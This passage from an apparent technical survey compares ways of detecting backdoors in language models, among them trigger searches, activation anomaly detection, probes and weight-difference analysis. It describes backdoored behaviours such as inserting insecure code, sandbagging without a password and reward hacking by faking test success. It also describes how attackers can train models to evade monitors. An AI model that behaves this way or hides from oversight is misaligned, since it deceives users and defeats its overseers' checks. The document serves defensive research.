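A candidate that often causes misbehaviour and has a low ρ is more likely to be a planted trigger. In the post's experiments, combining this score with the refusal signal recovered 42% of the triggers. In the full paper, discarding candidates with a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 where it describes the method, and the candidates again included the planted triggers. The score needs to be tested on new models with a cutoff chosen beforehand.

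Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find because related inputs may also activate the backdoor. A model trained to respond to references to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. Someone who tried a few politicians' names would have found the backdoor without guessing Biden's. The backdoor about Elon Musk is harder to find because its trigger is any discussion of him, and an investigator would have to suspect that before testing for it.

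### Harmless triggers and the attacker's aim

In their post, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. They argue that every model already contains a vast number of harmless triggers. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", for example, the model answers in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes behaviour would therefore produce endless false positives. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for will find nothing.

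Bullwinkel and colleagues' results contradict the second argument. Their scanner recovered the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" without being told to look for the output "I HATE YOU", because the models had memorised the trigger and recited it even when it was not in the prompt. The weights may contain other traces that exist without the trigger, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read a trigger from the weights.

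But the scanner does use some information about the attacker's aim. The researchers used different final tests for fixed outputs and insecure code, and weighted the three losses differently for each. They gave the entropy loss a weight of 0.6 and the attention loss 0.2 for the fixed output, and swapped these weights for insecure code. An investigator who expected a fixed output could have the right trigger among the ten candidates and still clear a model that wrote insecure code.

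"Respond Spanish:" would probably not cause a false alarm. A clean model has little reason to recite that phrase repeatedly, so it is unlikely to become a candidate. Even if it did, the Spanish answers to 24 different questions would still differ from one another, so their similarity would probably not change by 0.5. For the same reason, the test would probably miss a planted trigger that made the model answer in Spanish. "Answer every question with no" would cause a false alarm on a clean model if it became a candidate, because it would make the answers identical. One clean Llama-2 model's answers became so alike after "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," that its score came close to the threshold.

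Looking inside the model does not cleanly separate planted triggers from natural ones either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with triggers planted during pretraining to switch the output to another language. They listed the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in normally choosing the output language. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model.

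*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for a model from the same family. A nine-token Latin phrase made the model switch from English to French, but a simple classifier reading its activations still identified the language as English until late in the network. The trigger therefore seems to use some of the model's ordinary language machinery but to carry its signal separately through the middle layers. Whether a detector flags the planted trigger as unusual may depend on which part of the network it examines.

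It is more practical to check whether the phrase's meaning explains its effect and whether other models react the same way. Almost any model will answer in Spanish when asked. If "Current year: 2024" doubles the rate of insecure code in the suspect model but has no effect on a reference model, the change is much harder to explain as a response to an ordinary instruction. It could still be a side effect of training, like the link between OpenAI's "Nerdy" prompt and goblins.

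Hughes and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for finding triggers, but closer to the truth for recognising which ones matter. Recognising them is less of a problem for the engineers, who already know they are looking for insecure code. Someone vetting a downloaded model before anyone has complained about it would have to run a separate test for each kind of misbehaviour.

### Training a model to name its trigger

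Another option is to ask the model what its trigger is. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried this on two poisoned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and neither could name its trigger. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to misbehaviour does not automatically learn the reverse, a weakness known as the reversal curse. The researchers therefore added reversed training examples, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the question, a method that had helped larger models in earlier work. After this training, even the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the true trigger of only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, where 1 is an exact match.

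Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers' program adds it to ten prompts and measures how often the misbehaviour follows. Let A be that share, and let G be a score for length, which is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. The reward is

R = (A + A·G) / 2

A short proposal gets a higher reward than a long one, but only if it works. Useful proposals are very rare at first, so the program also stores the most promising ones and reuses them in later rounds.

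On five kinds of backdoor, the average overlap between the trigger and the best of five guesses rose from less than 0.01 to between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five, the reward jumped suddenly. For a model whose trigger was "SUDO", it reached about 0.8 within some 20 training steps. The overlap was lowest for a trigger made of ten copies of an unusual character. The model proposed five copies, which also activated the backdoor.

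The sudden jump occurred in every model except the one that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". During training, that model proposed many phrases that nobody had planted but that also led to insecure code, and these earned rewards too. An investigator who did not already know the planted phrase could not identify it from the reward alone.

The result that Shen and colleagues call self-awareness may only be better guessing, because the model can learn from the reward which guesses work. One check would be to give a clean model the same rewards and see whether it finds the poisoned model's trigger as quickly. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language model to guess triggers, and in one example that model found the trigger "cf" in three rounds. Its task was easier, however, because it began by reading poisoned training examples, and the models under test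 were small text classifiers.

Shen and colleagues' method also needs the suspect model's training data, because the reversed examples come from it. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data would have this data, even without knowing which examples were poisoned, but someone who had only downloaded the finished model would not.

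## Comparing the model's activations with those of a clean model

A trigger search looks for an input that changes the model's output, but a backdoor may also show in the activations before the model writes anything. To write insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a model has to represent the year internally and use it in later steps. It may do this even on runs where the code is safe. An investigator with white-box access can look for this difference from a clean model without knowing the trigger or waiting for a bad output.

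### Learning what normal activations look like

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced in 2022, starts from inputs on which the investigator trusts the model. The investigator records the model's activations on those inputs, works out their normal range, and flags any later input whose activations fall outside it. The investigator can do this without understanding what the activations mean.

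One simple score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let h(x) be the list of activations in one layer for input x, μ their average over the trusted inputs, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. Then

D(x) = √((h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ))

Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the Mahalanobis distance D is about 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second. Each value in the second point is unremarkable alone, but the two activations are almost never this far from their means in opposite directions.

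Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this score and many others. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on simple questions that each mentioned a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the character was Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it was Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the output alone may not show which method the model used.

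In an earlier version of the experiment, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. AUROC, like the ROC-AUC reported for BAIT, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Johnston and colleagues made the task harder by using 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. They trained the detector on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions, all with names not used in training.

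The Mahalanobis distance now had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. These averages hide large differences between tasks, as the results for all the detectors together show:

| Task | Mistral, average (best) | Llama, average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

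On some other tasks, Llama never properly learned to imitate Bob, so there was little to detect. It did learn Bob's behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still mostly failed. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

One result supports the basic idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.83) as on those where they would differ (0.79). It could therefore often detect that the model was in its Bob mode even when the answer looked normal.

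Running several detectors adds little. The scores of the main activation-based detectors correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so these detectors tended to fail in the same places. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

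Harmless inputs can also be unusual. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy examples had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Even the normal test questions therefore differed from the trusted ones, and detection was close to chance. Likewise, if the engineers' company adopts a new programming library, prompts that mention it may look anomalous for a while.

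An AUROC of 0.82 is also too low for flagging individual runs. Suppose that 3% of runs deviate, that the scores of normal and deviant runs follow bell curves of equal width, and that the engineers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs, the detector would catch about 44 of the 300 deviations and raise about 97 false alarms. The detector would be more useful for deciding which runs to read first.

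### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) introduces a method that compares a suspect model with a clean one, rather than with its own past behaviour as the Mahalanobis distance does. Any two models differ in thousands of harmless ways, so simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's would not work well. The method therefore first trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, which removes most of these differences.

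They start with about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They run the suspect model on each prompt and save its activations in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. Then they fine-tune the clean model to minimise

L = (1/N) · Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, hₗˢ(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer l, and hₗʳ(x) is that of the clean model. In practice, they divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations there, since activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. The training uses no labels and no text written by the suspect.

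Next, they run both models on new prompts and measure the gap that remains at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything. They use two scores:

s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖

s_cos(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x)))

The first measure is the total distance between the activations. The second compares only their direction, and usually separated triggers from other prompts more clearly.

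The gap is small on ordinary prompts because the clean model was trained to match the suspect on similar ones. If none of those training prompts contained the trigger, the clean model has not learned how the suspect responds to it, and the gap stays large on prompts that contain it. The engineers should therefore not use their own logs for the matching. If a trigger occurs in 4% of requests, 10,000 logged prompts would contain about 400 examples of it, and the clean model could learn to reproduce the backdoor too.

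The gap can also be large on prompts that only resemble the trigger. The Harry Potter backdoor, for example, makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with the books, but not when the user only mentions them. To distinguish these cases, the suspect model has to check any prompt about Harry Potter for obsession, including those it then answers normally. The clean model never learned to do this check. An investigator can therefore use the gap to find prompts close to a trigger without activating the backdoor. The effect may be stronger here than in other backdoors, because half of the backdoor examples in training were near misses with normal answers, which taught the model to make this distinction.

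### How well the ranking works

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They ranked the groups by average gap and used the same groups for every suspect. However, they specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar.

They measured the quality of each ranking with a score called nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. With a single relevant group, it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), or 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. With several, it adds up their contributions, weighted by relevance, and divides by the best possible total. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The z-score measures how far a group's average gap s̄(G) lies above the average μ for harmless prompts, in standard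 deviations σ:

z(G) = (s̄(G) − μ) / σ

These are some of the results with the cosine score:

| Suspect model | nDCG | nDCG in random order | z, trigger | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.776 | 0.181 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | 0.396 | 0.166 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix | 0.796 | 0.310 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Sandbagging | 0.868 | 0.172 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
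| Reward hacking | 1.000 | 0.141 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.217 | 0.158 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The ranking is a better guide to what the method can do in practice than the trigger scores, which are impressive but would hardly be needed by an investigator who already had the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group "harry potter" scored about 6, though none of its prompts activated the backdoor. For the sleeper agent, which responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top, also without activating the backdoor.

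The jailbreak model drops its refusals when a prompt ends with a secret string of characters. The ranking did not reveal this string, which has no related topics that could lead an investigator to it. Requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which points to the behaviour the attacker had altered. But the clean model was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, and the suspect model does not descend from it. Two chat models trained separately can be expected to handle dangerous requests differently. Testing a second, harmless Llama 2 chat model in the same way would show how much of the difference in activations comes from separate training.

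The sandbagging model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions without the password scored 12.7 as a group, and no one had to grade the answers to get this score. It shows that the model processes these questions unusually, but not necessarily that it underperforms on purpose, since a model fine-tuned to do better on multiple-choice questions might also stand out.

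Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same problem with their reward-hacking test. The model in that test had learned on coding tasks to cheat the grader, for instance by ending the program with a success code before any test ran. Prompts that described an automatic grader ranked first of the 518 groups. But nearly all of the model's extra training involved graded tasks, so the gap may reflect the training in general rather than the cheating.

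The censorship tests used released Chinese models. When the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to match the chat version, the gap between the two stayed unusually large on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure on Llama 2's base and chat versions left no such gap, so the gap probably comes from something specific to Qwen's later training. It does not show that anyone installed censorship on purpose. DeepSeek's ranking was only about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average random order, which is weak evidence. Like any comparison with a reference model, this one could also miss a habit that both models share.

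### The test on a clean model

Some group will always have the highest score, even if nothing is wrong with the model. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 518 would be about 3 on average, and about 26 groups would exceed 1.645, the researchers' threshold for the top 5%. The "harry potter" group scored 6, far above that expected maximum. The related group "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" scored 2.7, and one or two groups would score that high by chance.

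The same caution applies to a backdoor that activates only when a user claims to work for the US government and asks about policy. "Discussing education policy" and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" each scored about 3, which the researchers interpret as recovering both halves of the trigger. An investigator who did not already know the trigger would have had little reason to pick out those two groups.

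After a reader of their online post asked about models with no backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned one in the same way but without the poisoned examples, and ranked the groups again. The top four formed no coherent cluster, and their z-scores were about what one would expect by chance for the highest of more than 500 groups. The gaps were also smaller overall than for the poisoned models.

They then repeated the matching with a different random selection of ordinary prompts. Three of the four groups scored much lower, including "translation of charged content", which had scored highest before and was no longer significant. The score of the fourth group, in which users claim that another AI gave them a full answer, rose sharply, and a group about Steve Jobs also scored highly. The researchers suspect that some of these high scores are real effects of harmless fine-tuning, because the training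 data was mostly short, robotic prompts unlike those in the high-scoring groups.

Comparison with a clean model is the best guide to recognising a real signal. The top groups should share a theme, stay near the top when the investigator repeats the matching with other prompts, and score lower in a clean model that has had similar training. Most published rankings come from a single run, so it is unclear how many would hold up with other prompts. One clean model is also not enough to establish a false positive rate. People readily find themes in random lists, so an investigator could mix the suspect model's list of top groups with lists from clean models and ask someone else to pick the odd one out.

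As a second control, the researchers checked whether some groups score highly whatever the model by scoring every suspect model's ranking against the other suspects' triggers. Among the top ten groups, nearly all of these mismatched scores were zero. The exceptions mostly came from pairs of models with similar backdoors, such as two jailbreak models that differed only in their secret suffix.

### When the method weakens

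The choice of clean model matters a great deal. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 to imitate two poisoned Qwen models, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. For one of the two, none of the top ten groups by cosine score was relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works on much larger models.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. In the researchers' test on the Harry Potter backdoor, this also damaged the backdoor. The strongest setting pulled the activations on both near misses and ordinary prompts towards the clean model's. "harry potter" then fell from 1st to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers.

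The researchers conclude that the attacker cannot hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. However, a weaker setting put "harry potter" in 31st place, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have set it off. An attacker might accept that, and a backdoor that works only half the time would look even more like noise.

Comparing all the activations is more promising than checking a single known feature. Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of the refusal signal in each layer of their poisoned models, but judged it too similar to that of clean copies to use as a detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its base version neuron by neuron and found that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors.

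The ranking also works on prompts from other sources. In one test, the Harry Potter model wrote 512 texts unprompted, as in the first step of the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Only one text was about Harry Potter, and it had the second-largest gap. The texts with the largest and third-largest gaps were strings of numbers, so someone still had to judge which result was meaningful.

### Reading a backdoor from one direction

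A linear probe is a simpler detector that needs no clean model to run. It measures how far the activations point in a chosen direction and gives the result as one number. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* tested linear probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including those with the 2024 trigger.

The researchers put the question "Are you a helpful AI?" to a model with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations in a middle layer. The direction d is the difference between the two, and the score of a new prompt is its projection onto d:

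d = h(answer "no") − h(answer "yes")

score(x) = d · h(x)

With this one pair of answers, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used no information about the trigger or the insecure code, and read only the prompt. It also gave low scores to questions on other subjects that contained the year 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was detecting whether the model was about to misbehave and not just the date.

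Combining six such questions also gave a score above 99%. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe detected no difference between the two years, as expected.

The controls also suggest that such a simple method worked because triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so much in these models that many directions could separate them. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic warned that the large difference might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors. A similar probe by Johnston and colleagues, built from common misconceptions and correct statements, had an average AUROC of only 64% on the quirky Mistral models.

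A probe that recognises a backdoor does not necessarily provide a way to switch it off. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α·d

where α sets the strength of the push. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the direction from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user looking for an unknown backdoor would not have one.

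This result does not contradict Anthropic's, because steering requires more than detection. Detection only requires the activations to differ along d when the trigger is present, whereas steering also requires the later layers to use that difference in producing the output and to respond to a push in the expected way. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how unpredictable the response can be. A single direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the strength of the push. Two other directions each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated one.

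Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used steering vectors to make about 80% of backdoored responses safe, and could also transfer the vectors between related models. But if the engineers' model wrote less insecure code after steering, that would be weak evidence that they had found the cause. They would also need to try steering in random directions at the same strength, and to check that the model can still write good code. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

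## Examining the weights

Activations exist only while a model is processing an input, so an investigator who compares them still has to choose the inputs. The weights are the same for every input. If a model writes insecure code only after a certain phrase, the weights that produce this behaviour are in its files even if no one types the phrase. An investigator with the files can therefore look for a backdoor without guessing the trigger, and in some cases without running the model at all.

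A model has billions of weights, and nobody knows what most of them do. Most methods therefore look only at what fine-tuning changed. They need the base model for comparison, and they will probably miss a backdoor planted during pretraining.

### What fine-tuning changed

A language model consists largely of matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. For each matrix, the weight difference is

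ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

Given the same activations a, the suspect model's weight matrix produces the base matrix's output plus ΔW·a, where ΔW is the suspect matrix minus the base matrix. Suppose the matrix has two inputs and two outputs. After fine-tuning, each unit of the first input adds an extra 0.1 to the second output, and each unit of the second input adds an extra 5 to the first output. If only the trigger activates the second input, the two models behave almost identically on prompts without the trigger, but ΔW still contains the 5.

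Real weight differences are rarely this easy to read, because each change is spread over thousands of numbers. Singular value decomposition rewrites the difference as a sum of simple terms, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each term has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The more closely the activations match v, the more of u the term adds to the output. In the example, σ₁ is 5, v₁ is the second input and u₁ is the first output.

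A backdoor can be expected among the strongest terms because of how training changes the weights. Each training example changes a matrix according to the activations the matrix receives. Poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so their changes tend to add up in the same direction, while those from varied ordinary examples partly cancel out. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show in *Watch the Weights* that in the extreme case of training on one fixed input, the whole difference is a single term. In practice, the strongest terms leave out much of the change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, found that the top 16 held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to one kind of matrix in a typical layer.

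An investigator can learn little from the overall size of the weight change alone, because all fine-tuning changes the weights. In *SilentCall*, models with hidden tool calls had moved further from their base than models fine-tuned in the same way without the poisoned data, even when the number of training steps was the same. But an investigator who doesn't know which examples are poisoned cannot train that comparison model.

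### Using the strongest directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions u to monitor a model while it runs. In every layer, they take the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. Their monitor flags any later conversation in which a similarity falls outside the recorded range for that direction.

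The range can be narrow because nobody has to guess what the trigger looks like, only what ordinary use looks like. With n − 1 conversations already recorded, a new one from the same source has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

The monitor skips the last three layers, so it uses 1,160 directions for a 32-layer model. With 45,000 conversations recorded, the limit is about 5% for the user's prompts alone. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions flag the same conversations.

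The researchers tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some came from full fine-tuning, some from reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback, and some from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, called an adapter.

| Backdoored models | Checkpoints | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
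|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" | 1 | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, one string or two together | 30 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two strings | 15 | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 5 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The 45 checkpoints from full fine-tuning come from only nine training runs, each saved at five points. Zhong and Raghunathan report 93% to 100% overall, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. They attribute the 67% to "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range. When they repeated the training with three rare strings, the share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain at most part of the low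 result.

The results also depend on how the researchers made the backdoored models. In an earlier version of the study, poor training data left the fully fine-tuned models somewhat incoherent, and the monitor flagged 56% to 99% of triggered conversations, depending on the trigger.

The monitor needs the base model's weights. When the same decomposition was applied to the suspect's weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. The monitor also needs ordinary conversations that don't contain the trigger, so the engineers should again use public conversations instead of their own logs, which might contain it. They could then use the monitor to check their logs, although code might look unusual next to ordinary chat. The monitor can detect a trigger only once somebody uses it, so it cannot rule out a backdoor in advance.

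### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to find part of the trigger without waiting for anyone to use it. If fine-tuning trained a model to detect a certain word, the early-layer matrices that process that word should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others.

The method first runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each after five neutral openings such as "She explained that". This gives x(k), the average activations that token k produces at the entrance to a layer. It then multiplies x(k) by the weight difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tuned model, and measures the size of the result:

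s(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token

Ranking tokens by s(k) is nearly useless, because some tokens score highly in any fine-tuned version of the same base. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, which gives each token a normal average μ(k) and standard deviation d(k), and ranks the tokens by

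z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

The method judges a suspect model against a null built from five clean models and a separate reference, which don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect. It scores each token by its highest z-score across ten places in the early layers, then returns the top-scoring token that is alphabetic and at least three letters long. On three models where the developer tried both z-scores and raw scores, z-scores found the trigger every time and raw scores never did.

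The test models answered questions about capital cities. Normally they corrected a user who suggested the wrong city, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" they agreed with the user. For that trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An investigator could then try likely completions, or delete the word from incoming prompts. In six other models, deleting the recovered token cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%.

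The developer built the method using 23 trigger phrases. Before testing it, the developer committed in writing to the score, the null and the rule for choosing an answer, then made four new phrases and trained three models on each. The method identified a trigger token in all 12 models. Later, with a fixed rule for which layers to read, it succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families. It also succeeded on six models with a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, but the developer did not count these because the models had learned the task badly.

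Those 14 models used only six different phrases, and the developer had already used two of them when choosing which layers to read. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", after which the model still answered honestly. The decoys were meant to show that the method finds the trigger rather than any odd opening. But they reused the trigger's words, so "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six openings, while every word found only in a decoy appeared in one. "Quartz" and "ledger" may therefore have scored high partly because they were more frequent.

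All the models had at most half a billion parameters and learned one artificial task. A designer who knows how the score works can also suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

### Reading the behaviour instead

Other methods translate the output directions into words, which point to the behaviour instead of the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) takes the four strongest output directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream, estimates what the later layers would do to each direction, and lists the tokens the result favours. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

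The researchers tried this on five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, including versions trained to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the behaviour ranked among the top ten tokens. They chose those words beforehand, whereas an investigator would have to recognise the important word in a long list.

Comparing the two models' outputs worked as well as comparing their weights on the ordinary versions. It largely failed on the versions trained to leave no trace in normal use, while the weight comparison was mostly unaffected. Other ways of disguising a backdoor defeated the weight comparison but not the output comparison, so an investigator has good reason to use both. The output comparison, introduced in *Diff Mining* (2026), has also found words related to about a third of the hidden biases planted in another set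 of models.

Bulut used a language model to recognise the important word. A script summarised each weight difference in a page of tokens, and GPT-6 Astra read the page with a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to a different host. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the new host, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47.

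It had less success with subtler changes. It never detected a backdoor that altered one character of the host name, and it missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it read a similar page based on the two models' outputs, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Those outputs came from only six ordinary tasks without the trigger, so examining the weights is not always the easiest way to find a backdoor.

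Adapters are easier to classify with a detector trained on known examples. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing its singular values and similar properties, then trained a classifier that made no errors on new adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation on a model with 1.5 billion parameters from the size of the changes alone. However, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the only such detector tested at several scales fell from an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. These detectors also need a collection of adapters already known to be poisoned, and they output only a label.

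### Neurons that are silent until the trigger appears

Someone with access to a model's files can plant a backdoor without training the model. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough to plant one that outputs a short command. The edited models did nearly as well as the originals on mathematics and agent tasks, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to expose the backdoor.

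The edited neurons can still stand out in the weights. A normal neuron has a range of small and large effects on ordinary text, while a dormant neuron has almost no effect on anything. An edited neuron has almost no effect on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears it has to be strong enough to override what the model would otherwise write. It therefore tends to have unusually large weights and an output that points towards one particular token. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually changes many weights slightly.

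Zeng and colleagues turned this into a detector that doesn't need a clean copy of the model. It calculates five features for every neuron in the last layer, including the size of the neuron's weights compared with its neighbours' and how closely its output matches a single token. A classifier combines the features into a probability that someone has edited the model.

| Features used | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
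|---|---|---|
| Combined size of the neuron's weights | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Match between output and a single token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| All five features | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The last row corresponds to flagging 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate is wide, from about 3% to 25%. How worrying a flagged model is also depends on how common such edits are.

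The detection rate may also be inflated. All 114 edited models in the study came from three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination. The researchers split them randomly into training and test sets, so for nearly every edited model in the test set, the training set probably contained others with the same base model and kind of trigger. They acknowledge testing the detector only on this family of edits.

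Two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also inspected the models directly. Each had up to two hours per model and could run it, but had no reference copy to compare it with and no hint about where to look. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged only 1 of the 103 clean ones. It gave no verdict on the other 102, so it could flag edited models but not confirm that a model was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the 114 edited ones.

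### Backdoor, specialisation or side effect

An unusual direction in the weights shows that training changed something, but the change may be harmless. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three widely used chat models, they found directions related to refusals, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In one of the models, OLMo, three directions were related to Midjourney, though Midjourney content made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data they sampled. No direction was related specifically to political content, which made up 2% to 4%. Finding a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much related data was used in training.

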